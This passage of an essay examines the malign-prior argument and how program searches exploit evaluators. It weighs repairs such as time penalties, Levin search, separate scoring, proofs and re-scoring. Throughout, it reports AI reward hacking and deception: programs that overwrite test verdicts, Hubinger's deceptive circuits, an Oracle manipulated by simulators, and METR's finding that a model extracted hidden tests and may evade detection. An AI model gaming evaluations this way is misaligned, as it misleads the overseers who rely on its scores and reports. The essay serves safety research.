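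Christiano considers the comparison unfair. If one program can search many universes for important decisions, another can search them for signals that agents have deliberately created, which he thinks are easier to specify than important decisions. The critic agrees that searching for signals would shorten the agents' program, and guesses that the two searches are within 8 to 15 bits of each other. With a gap that small, and the other estimates so rough, either program could be the shorter one.

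### Can the agents control the output?

The manipulating program prints whatever its reading rule picks out, and the agents have to get their message to that place. In the Game of Life, the simplest rule reads one cell from the first step, long before any agents exist to control it. Xu reports Christiano's reply that honest programs have the same difficulty, because they can't start reading a camera before someone has built it. A late start also takes few bits to specify if the starting time is a large number with a short description. Another rule might read a cell too often for any machine to change it between readings. The agents would then have to use the simplest place they can control, which may make R larger.

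The *Response* raises a more basic problem. The agents can study the laws of their universe, but nothing in that universe reveals how the program turns the universe's state into output. For every program that prints 1 in a given situation, an equally short one prints 0. The critic concludes that agents who want to change a prediction can't tell which action would change it.

Christiano replies that the agents lose one bit to this uncertainty, and that the program for the camera loses the same bit. If the agents have the code the wrong way round, the whole sequence is inverted and fails to match the data from the start, so the program is ruled out without affecting the prediction. The agents only need some of the programs that contain them to print the right sequence. They can also try many outputs at once, for example by writing the message in high-energy particles, in star-sized clumps of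 matter or with vast numbers of cameras. By contrast, nobody chose the location of a camera on Earth so that a short program could read it.

The reply about inverted codes is convincing because the prior keeps only programs that have matched the data so far. But the reply doesn't show that any place under the agents' control has a short description. Christiano concedes that a camera on the early Earth has an advantage, which he considers tiny, because it comes earlier in history, in a world with fewer other things to read.

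The critic also doubts that the agents would have a motive to distort their world's output. If they believe that someone keeps their world running only while its output is accurate, distorting it would risk their existence. Christiano answers that nobody needs to be running their world at all. He imagines a user who reasons about the prior in the abstract, and an output that begins only when the agents send something.

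### What influence costs, and whether rivals cancel out

The prior doesn't penalise running time, but the agents have to use their own universe's resources to study other universes, and they could use those resources for something else. Xu replies that the agents can do most of this work once and use it for many targets. Some universes may also have far more computing power than others. The agents need more resources if the user's decision depends on precise details of history, because their simulation then has to be very accurate.

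Christiano suggests that agents could use fewer resources by making the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which would reduce their programs' weight by about 7 bits. The critic objects that a 1% chance of making the attempt also brings only 1% of the benefit, so an attempt that isn't worth making with certainty isn't worth making at 1% either. But influence isn't proportional to weight. In Christiano's example, agents whose programs have 1,000 times the weight of the honest one control 99.9% of the prediction, and they still control 99.8% if they halve their weight. At 1%, by the same arithmetic, they would have ten times the honest program's weight and control about 91%. This works only for agents whose programs start with far more weight than the honest one.

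Different agents would presumably want different things, so their efforts might cancel out and leave none with a reason to try. Xu replies that a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so for any one programming language the simplest universe of agents may have most of the influence. A hundred equally simple universes could also take turns, each trying 1% of the time, or they could reach a bargain.

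Even if the agents did cancel out, the user would not get the honest prediction, so rivalry protects the user only if it stops the agents from trying to manipulate the prediction. Suppose the honest program gives a 99% chance that the next bit is 1, but manipulating programs have nearly all the weight. If that weight is split evenly between 1 and 0, the prior gives 1 a probability of about 50%.

### A predictor with no place in its own world

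Cole Wyeth long thought that the argument described no real fault. He reasoned that if the prior's inferences are correct and give a high probability to living in a simulation, its users should believe it too. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he explains why he partly changed his mind. Anyone who uses a predictor knows that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Solomonoff's prior doesn't include this assumption, so it doesn't favour a computer over the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust as the source of its data.

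An honest program therefore needs bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to something that makes decisions. Agents who want to influence decisions look only at decision-makers, so a program that relies on them can leave out most of this information. In the invented table, it makes up most of the 150 bits for finding the camera. Suppose a different prior assumed that the data go to a predictor whose user is making an important decision, and that picking out one of the trillion such cases took 40 bits. The honest total would fall to 340 bits, and the manipulating program, at 370, would be longer.

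In a review posted below Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the danger extends beyond Solomonoff's prior to any sufficiently powerful AI that favours simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. Such an AI has to explain why it sees the world from its particular position, and a simulation built around that position provides a short explanation. She thinks a robust defence probably has to change the form of the hypotheses, because limiting the AI's reasoning power would stop working once the AI became more capable.

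Wyeth also quotes Wei Dai's version of the accounting, in which the agents' universe has the same laws of physics as ours. The two programs then differ only in the starting state and the pointer to the data. If one universe of agents runs a trillion copies of ours, and pointing to any one copy takes about as many bits as pointing to the original, the copies together have a trillion times the original's weight. Wei Dai adds that the agents can stop each copy some time after interfering with it and restart it from an untouched state, so their share needn't shrink over time.

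Wyeth replies that a program also has to specify when the agents interfere. At most 2^k moments have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so moments with short descriptions become rarer over time. Each one that passes without interference counts against the hypothesis, and the predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in such a simulation. But description lengths grow very slowly, so the possibility could affect its predictions for many years.

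Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but thinks it depends on many assumptions. The agents' universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants have to care about other universes. The user's universe has to be computable and preferably simple. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

### The same argument without Solomonoff

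In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi replaces the sum over programs with an Oracle, a highly intelligent AI that honestly predicts the results of decisions. Humans ask it whether their president will look back with approval on a war with an alien civilisation, or on giving in to the aliens' demands. The Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so it is probably in a simulation. It also concludes that whoever runs such simulations probably has values closer to the aliens'. It therefore expects the simulators to show it a satisfied president if it recommends giving in, so it makes that recommendation.

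The Oracle favours simulators who run many simulations, whereas Solomonoff's prior favours simulators whose outputs have short descriptions. Matolcsi considers the arguments otherwise the same. His version shows that the argument can work without a simplicity prior, but it still needs a way to compare the numbers of simulated and real Oracles. In an infinite universe both numbers may be infinite, and description length is one of the weightings he considers for that case.

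Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is to ask the Oracle for a probability. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated Oracles for every real one, but a real decision affects a million times as much as a simulated one. The Oracle correctly puts the chance that it is in the real situation at about one in 1,000. But the real case accounts for about 99.9% of what is at stake, so the humans should decide as if the situation were real. A description-length penalty doesn't help, because it changes only the probabilities.

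### Does a practical approximation inherit the problem?

No program can compute Solomonoff's prior, so agents inside a program can't compute it or simulate anyone who uses it. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, asks how the agents could then find out which actions would have the effect they want. They could simulate someone who uses a computable approximation, but it isn't clear that influencing the approximation would influence the prior.

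Simulating the user of an approximation causes another difficulty. The agents can influence the approximation only if it runs the program that contains them, so their simulation of the user has to include a simulation of themselves, which runs more slowly than they do. By the time it reaches the moment when the user reads their output, that moment is long past in their own world, and they can no longer change what they wrote.

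A reply below the post compares the agents to one of ten experts advising a government. An expert can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and exploit that process, without simulating the government. Agents could likewise reason about the prior's users without simulating them in full. This answers the point about slowness, but nostalgebraist expects that working out which prediction to distort would be much harder, because it requires forecasting another world's distant future.

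Another reply describes an approximation that runs the first N programs for N steps each and then increases N. The estimated weights can only rise, and they approach the true ones, so a user with enough computing power would eventually reach the programs that contain agents. However, nostalgebraist points out that the user can't compute how close the approximation is. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that there is a related tension between two standard defences of Solomonoff's theory. One is that priors based on different languages converge as data accumulate, and the other is that computable approximations exist. If that is right, someone who relies on an approximation can't assume that more data will remove the effect of the language. This matters here because the agents would look for users whose language suits them.

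LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list of essays on the subject, includes Charlie Steiner's "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal". The case for that view is that nobody has a machine that computes the prior. A real search with a time limit would stop simulating a universe long before life appeared in it. The search might still reason about such universes without simulating them, but predicting what their inhabitants would want, and which output would achieve it, is extremely hard.

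One commenter on Wyeth's essay prefers a version of Solomonoff's method that limits both program length and running time. Its predictions are guaranteed to lose at most about L(P) bits more in total than those of any program P within the limits, where a prediction that gives the actual outcome a probability of q loses −log2 q bits. Another commenter replies that these limits probably exclude any full simulation of our universe, so the remaining programs are efficient methods of prediction rather than theories about the world. One of them might have goals of its own, and it could predict well for any length of time before making a false prediction that served those goals.

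The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it limits only the total loss. Giving the actual outcome a probability of one in 1,000 adds about 10 bits to that loss. If the best honest program is 500 bits long, the guarantee allows about 50 such errors, and all of them could affect important decisions.

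## Which changes to the penalty or the evaluator help?

One of Wyeth's commenters preferred limiting running time as well as length in Solomonoff's method, and the same change is an obvious repair for an ordinary program search. It could help against the general exploit on the toy machine, which is short but slow because it writes to every memory cell. Whether a repair works depends on the kind of program the designer needs to stop. For example, adding tests makes lookup tables and specific hacks longer, but not general exploits.

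### Charging for time

Suppose the solution on the toy machine takes 1,000 steps per test and the lookup table takes 100. With 20 tests, the solution needs 20,000 steps, and the general exploit needs 196,608 for one pass through the memory. The table compares two ways of adding the running time t to the length L. Levin's cost adds the logarithm of t, while the linear charge adds one bit for every 1,000 steps. All figures are invented.

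| Program | Length in bits | Steps | L + log2 t | L + t/1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended solution | 120 | 20,000 | 134.3 | 140 |
| Lookup table | 200 | 2,000 | 211 | 202 |
| Specific hack | 480 | 20 | 484.3 | 480 |
| General exploit | 32 | 196,608 | 49.6 | 228.6 |

Levin's penalty still favours the general exploit by a wide margin. Doubling the running time adds only one bit, so even a memory of 2^64 cells would raise the exploit's penalty to just 97.6 bits.

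The linear time penalty favours the solution if the rate is at least about one bit per 2,000 steps, but only with 12 to 108 tests. With fewer tests, the lookup table has the lowest total penalty. With more, the exploit again has a lower total than the solution, because each extra test adds 1,000 steps to the solution and none to the exploit, which overwrites every verdict in the same pass. Penalising the average time per test is worse. With 20 tests, the solution's total would then be 121 bits and the exploit's about 42.

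A cut-off on run time can also work. If the evaluator stops every run after 50,000 steps, the loop covers about a quarter of the memory and reaches perhaps 5 of the 20 verdict cells. Correcting the other 15 results takes about 138 bits, which brings the exploit's total to 170. The designer has to know roughly how long a genuine solution needs, though, because a cut-off of 15,000 steps would stop the solution too.

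Time penalties have little effect on exploits that don't search. If the 20 verdict cells were next to each other, one more instruction could start the loop at the first of them. This exploit would take 56 bits and about 60 steps, and would be penalised less than the solution under either time penalty. The dropped slice and the nine-line file for SWE-bench don't search either. Rewarding speed can even encourage exploits, as when Li and colleagues' models learned to write programs that exit at once.

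Secret keys do help if the penalty is Levin's cost. On the version of the toy machine where each cell has its own secret key, a 56-bit program could try every key, and making the keys longer barely lengthened the program. But trying all 128-bit keys on all cells takes about 2^146 steps, so the program's Levin cost is about 56 + 146 = 202. Keys of 61 bits would already be enough to raise its Levin cost above the solution's, as long as the program can't read the keys from memory.

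A penalty on computation might also favour the translator over the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues found this more promising than a penalty on length. The translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions, whereas the simulator has to compute what a human would conclude. The advantage is fragile because it requires training questions so hard that the simulator can't always answer them correctly.

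### Levin search

Levin's cost comes from a search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes it as a way of inverting a function: given g and x, find a y for which g(y) = x. The method runs all programs in parallel, gives each a share 2^(−L) of the computing time, and checks every output by computing g. If a program of length L finds y, and its run and the check together take t steps, the whole search takes at most

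2^L × t

steps. The logarithm of this is L + log2 t.

Schaul and Schmidhuber's *Towards Practical Universal Search* gives a version of Levin search that works in phases. In phase k, the search runs each program of length L ≤ k bits for at most 2^(k−L) steps, and it stops at the first output that passes the check. A program that needs t steps can therefore first finish in phase L + log2 t, rounded up, so the search tries programs roughly in order of Levin's cost.

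On the toy machine, the general exploit would succeed in phase 50 and the solution in phase 135. By Kraft's inequality, phase k takes at most 2^k steps in total. At a billion steps per second, the search would find the exploit within about 26 days but could take around 3 × 10^24 years to find the solution.

Levin search's protection against exploits comes from its check rather than its time penalty. The check receives only the output y and computes g(y) itself. If g is correct and the program can't interfere with the computation, the program has no verdict to overwrite. The toy machine doesn't meet this condition because it stores the verdicts where the program can write to them.

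Schaul and Schmidhuber also suggest shortening the solution by giving short codes to instructions that suit the kind of problem. In a general-purpose language, even a 50-bit solution can slow the search by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. If three such instructions of 8 bits each were enough for the task on the toy machine, the solution would take 24 bits, 8 fewer than the loop.

The search language doesn't have to be able to express every program. In a trial on 100 logic problems, a "program" was just a choice between two existing solvers, with a random seed for one of them. No program in that language can write to a verdict cell, so neither kind of memory-writing exploit exists. But the language excludes any solution its designer didn't foresee. Schaul and Schmidhuber call the trade-off between generality and speed unresolvable, since a faster search needs a more biased language.

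### Penalising size and time together

A designer could penalize length and running time together by measuring the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function as the program. Such a circuit has no loops, so each repetition of a step needs its own gates.

Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) considers whether this kind of penalty could rule out deceptive programs, which perform well in training but cause harm elsewhere. A simplicity prior might select a short, powerful optimiser with a goal of its own, which behaves well in training so that the training process will keep it. But this optimiser needs extra time to check whether training is over, so a penalty on running time should favour a program that doesn't need the check. Christiano had conjectured that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception.

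Hubinger's counterexample is a circuit that searches for a good policy and then runs it. Suppose this is the smallest circuit that succeeds on a set of tasks, which might include learning to classify images from supplied examples. Suppose also that on one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy. The set can be merged into a single task, in which the starting situation determines which of the original tasks applies. The merged task has the same standard for success as the original set, so the same circuit is the smallest one that meets it, and this circuit is deceptive in at least one situation.

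The penalty fails here because it applies to the whole circuit, while the inner search selects policies by its own criterion, so the fastest search does not necessarily find the fastest policy. If the inner search favours short policies, the problems of a simplicity prior return.

One reader of the essay pointed out that the proof doesn't use any property of deception, so it would work equally well for "exploits the evaluator". The proof shows that a bad case in a set of tasks implies a single bad task, but the reverse is trivially true, so it replaces one open question with another. Another reader doubted that the smallest circuit would search, because storing good policies directly would be faster. Hubinger replied that storing answers becomes impractical when there are very many tasks, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The reader accepted this but still expected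 direct rules of thumb to be faster than a search.

On the toy machine, a penalty linear in running time would rule out a program that ran its own Levin search, because finding the loop could take up to 2^51 steps. The counterexample matters for tasks so hard that an honest program also has to search. Hubinger concludes that a time penalty may be part of a solution but can't be all of it.

### Changing the machine

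Instead of changing the penalty, a designer can limit what a program can do. The table shows the effect of three such limits on the toy machine.

| Change | Lookup table | Specific hack | General exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No writes to computed addresses | No effect | No effect | About 1.6 million bits instead of 32 |
| A fresh machine for each test | No effect | Same length | Same length, but n times as many steps |
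| Scoring in a separate process | No effect | Impossible | Impossible |

The first change removes the loop, so adding tests can now make the solution the shortest program. This takes more than ten tests and works only if the solution doesn't need the missing instruction.

Running each test on a fresh machine fixes the linear time penalty. The exploit's loop is no longer than before, but it has to overwrite the memory again in every test. The exploit's total penalty is now about 32 + 197n, compared with 120 + n for the solution, so the solution's is lower for any number of tests. Resetting the machine also stops damage in one test from affecting the next, so each pass is a separate observation, as the proof of the Occam bound assumes. However, the verdict cell has to move between tests, because if every fresh machine keeps its one verdict at the same address, a single 24-bit write defeats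 all the tests.

If a separate process does the scoring, it receives only the program's answers and compares them in memory that the program can't reach. For example, running the test script on an unpatched copy of PHP would have stopped GenProg's patches from changing their own scores. The answers should also arrive as plain numbers or text. If the evaluator accepts objects that define their own behaviour, a program can still return a list that misreports its length.

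The program must also be unable to read the evaluator's hidden tests and answers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found examples of this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Neither method involves changing a verdict. A model that has obtained the hidden answers can write them into an ordinary lookup table, and the evaluator will correctly report that the outputs match.

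Giving each agent its own copy of the project files isolates the candidates from each other, but not from the evaluator. Vesper, the search by Ishibashi and colleagues, does this to keep agents from overwriting each other's work. With four agents in parallel, this made the search 3.2 to 3.9 times faster. Each copy includes the evaluation code, and the runs that recorded scores above 10 billion also used this arrangement.

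### Checking the output

A program that stays within its own process can still return invalid output. After finding the dropped slice, Poudel and colleagues made their evaluator check each policy's output before measuring accuracy. The policy must return exactly the permitted number of tokens, with no repeats and no positions outside the text. The evaluator marks any other output as invalid, which keeps the program out of the archive.

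The check removes the exploit's 40-bit length advantage, because a policy now needs the slice, or something equivalent, to get any score. It has no effect on a lookup table, whose outputs look normal, or on a program that overwrites the verdict afterwards.

Policies that keep tokens in blocks of 20 get a looser check, because the number they keep only approximates the number permitted. The check requires at least one position, no invalid or repeated positions, and the same count for every text in a batch. As described, a policy that kept every token could pass, so the protection depends on the block selector working as intended. The researchers also propose a check for outputs that include every token, which would close this gap.

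Their other proposal is to make OpenEvolve reject any edit outside the marked region, which they estimate would take about ten lines of code. This might have prevented more than the second exploit, because an earlier edit outside the markers in the same run had cut a data structure from 22 fields to 5. They haven't reported a search with all the repairs in place, so nobody knows what exploits would come next.

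Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 on the circle problem when they reported the unscreened runs. Applying the same rule during the search would have kept those programs from becoming parents. It wouldn't catch a false score of 2.7, which is above the best known result but below the theoretical limit. To catch such a score, the evaluator would have to take the circles' positions and radii, check for overlaps, and add up the radii itself.

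### Asking for a proof

Tests cover only some inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. Hutter describes an algorithm that uses proofs to find fast programs. The user supplies a formal specification, which can be a correct but slow program p*. The algorithm then does three things in parallel:

- It goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. When it finds a proof that some program p computes the same function as p* and takes at most t(x) steps on input x, it adds p to a list (10% of the computing time).
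- It calculates the time bounds of the programs on the list for the input at hand (10%).
- It runs the program with the lowest bound found so far (80%).

For any program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to compute t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x.

Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, with the standard method, which takes about 2n³ steps, as the specification. Nobody knows whether a method exists that takes only some multiple of n² log n steps. If one exists and has the necessary proofs, Hutter's algorithm will be at most about five times slower than that method, apart from a constant.

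A lookup table that covers only the tests doesn't compute the same function as p*, and neither does a program that only overwrites verdicts. If the formal system proves only true statements, neither can be on the list. The requirement therefore excludes all three classes without any tests. It also makes a preference for short programs safer, because every program that remains is correct. Hutter shows that the fastest program for a function is among the shortest programs that provably compute it.

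The main practical obstacle is the constant c, which doubles with every extra bit in the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, it exceeds 10^300 steps. Checking a given proof takes far fewer steps, roughly the square of its length, so a search could instead require each candidate to come with its own proof.

The method also applies only to problems whose solutions have formal proofs of correctness and quickly computable time bounds, according to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017). Hutter says it doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems. A wrong specification is just as bad. If the designer of the toy machine specified that every verdict cell must read "pass" at the end of the run, the 32-bit loop would satisfy the specification, and the proof would probably be short.

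### Re-scoring the winners

When there is no formal specification, the designer can run the search and then retest the programs it selects with a second evaluator. Qi and colleagues did this for the published repairs and rejected 73% of the patches that GenProg had accepted. This is probably the clearest measurement of how much retesting can help, though most of the patches that passed were also wrong.

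A second evaluator catches an exploit only if it lacks the flaw that the exploit uses. Suppose the second evaluator on the toy machine is a slightly altered copy of the first, which also keeps its verdicts in writable memory but in different cells. The specific hack then writes to the wrong cells and fails, but the more general loop passes both evaluators with no extra bits. The second evaluator should therefore have a different author and preferably a different design. A lookup table will still pass both unless the second evaluator uses new inputs.

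The second evaluator also has to stay outside the search. Suppose one exploit in a hundred also passes it. If the designer re-scores a single exploit, the risk of accepting it is 1%. But if the designer rejects each failure and keeps searching until a program passes, the chance that at least one of the first 100 exploits passes is 63%. The search is then selecting for programs that pass both evaluators.

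### Auditing agents

When Vesper's reviewing agent flags a program, Vesper excludes it from the pool of parents. An agent that reads code could in principle recognise any of the three classes, including a lookup table that passes every test. Ishibashi and colleagues report how many programs the agent flagged but not how often it was right, so it is unknown how many exploits it missed or how many legitimate programs it removed.

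The audits also used part of a fixed budget of 40 million tokens. With the stronger model, the audited runs produced about a quarter fewer programs than the unaudited ones (338 against 452 in one set-up and 568 against 742 in the other). The audited runs' best valid scores were not measurably better, as the earlier comparison showed.

The auditor flagged nothing from the weaker model, and the audited runs with that model did slightly worse. Their best scores were 2.612 and 2.627, compared with 2.636 in both unaudited set-ups. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute this to the audited runs producing fewer programs. But those runs produced only 3% and 8% fewer, and each figure comes from just two runs, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

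An auditing agent is part of the evaluator and can have flaws too. For example, a program could include comments that misdescribe what it does, and a long enough search might select for comments that mislead the agent.

### A learned preference for correct code

The repair system Prophet changes the order in which the search tries programs, whereas an auditor rejects them one at a time. Long and Rinard (2016) give the reason for changing the order in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, which examines 16 configurations of the search spaces of Prophet and its predecessor SPR. For each bug, a search space typically contained at most one correct patch. Wrong patches that passed every test were typically orders of magnitude more common. If there are a thousand such wrong patches for each correct one, picking out the correct patch takes about 10 bits of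 information that the tests can't provide.

Prophet gets some of this information from its model of human patches, which Long and Rinard, in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, describe as independent of any particular application. According to Long and Rinard's conference summary, *Prophet* (2016), the system generated correct patches for 15 of 69 bugs, compared with 11 for the best previous system, which used hand-written rules to set the order. (The 69 are probably the 105 cases from the earlier studies without the 36 deliberate changes.)

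Repairing four more bugs is a useful but modest improvement. The figures count only correct repairs, so they don't measure how many exploits the ranking avoided. A learned model could well give a low probability to a loop that overwrites the whole memory, if human patches never contain one. It would probably penalise the dropped slice much less, because the shortened line is ordinary Python that would be correct in another program.

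### What a high score still shows

A high score rules out the vast majority of programs, which neither do the task nor exploit the evaluator. It doesn't help a designer tell a solution from an exploit if both would get that score. Suppose the designer considers the two equally likely. Passing another thousand tests that both would pass leaves the odds at one to one. Passing one check that the solution would certainly pass, and the exploit would pass only 5% of the time, raises the odds in favour of the solution to 20 to one.

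When a score summarises many runs, it also depends on how the evaluator counts runs that involved an exploit. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It calculated the time horizon in three ways.

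| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. No length penalty was involved, so this is evidence about scoring rather than simplicity. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR instead judged the model's abilities from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond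 the state of the art.

These figures also include only the cheating that METR detected, so a lower rate in a later model would not necessarily mean less cheating. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection.
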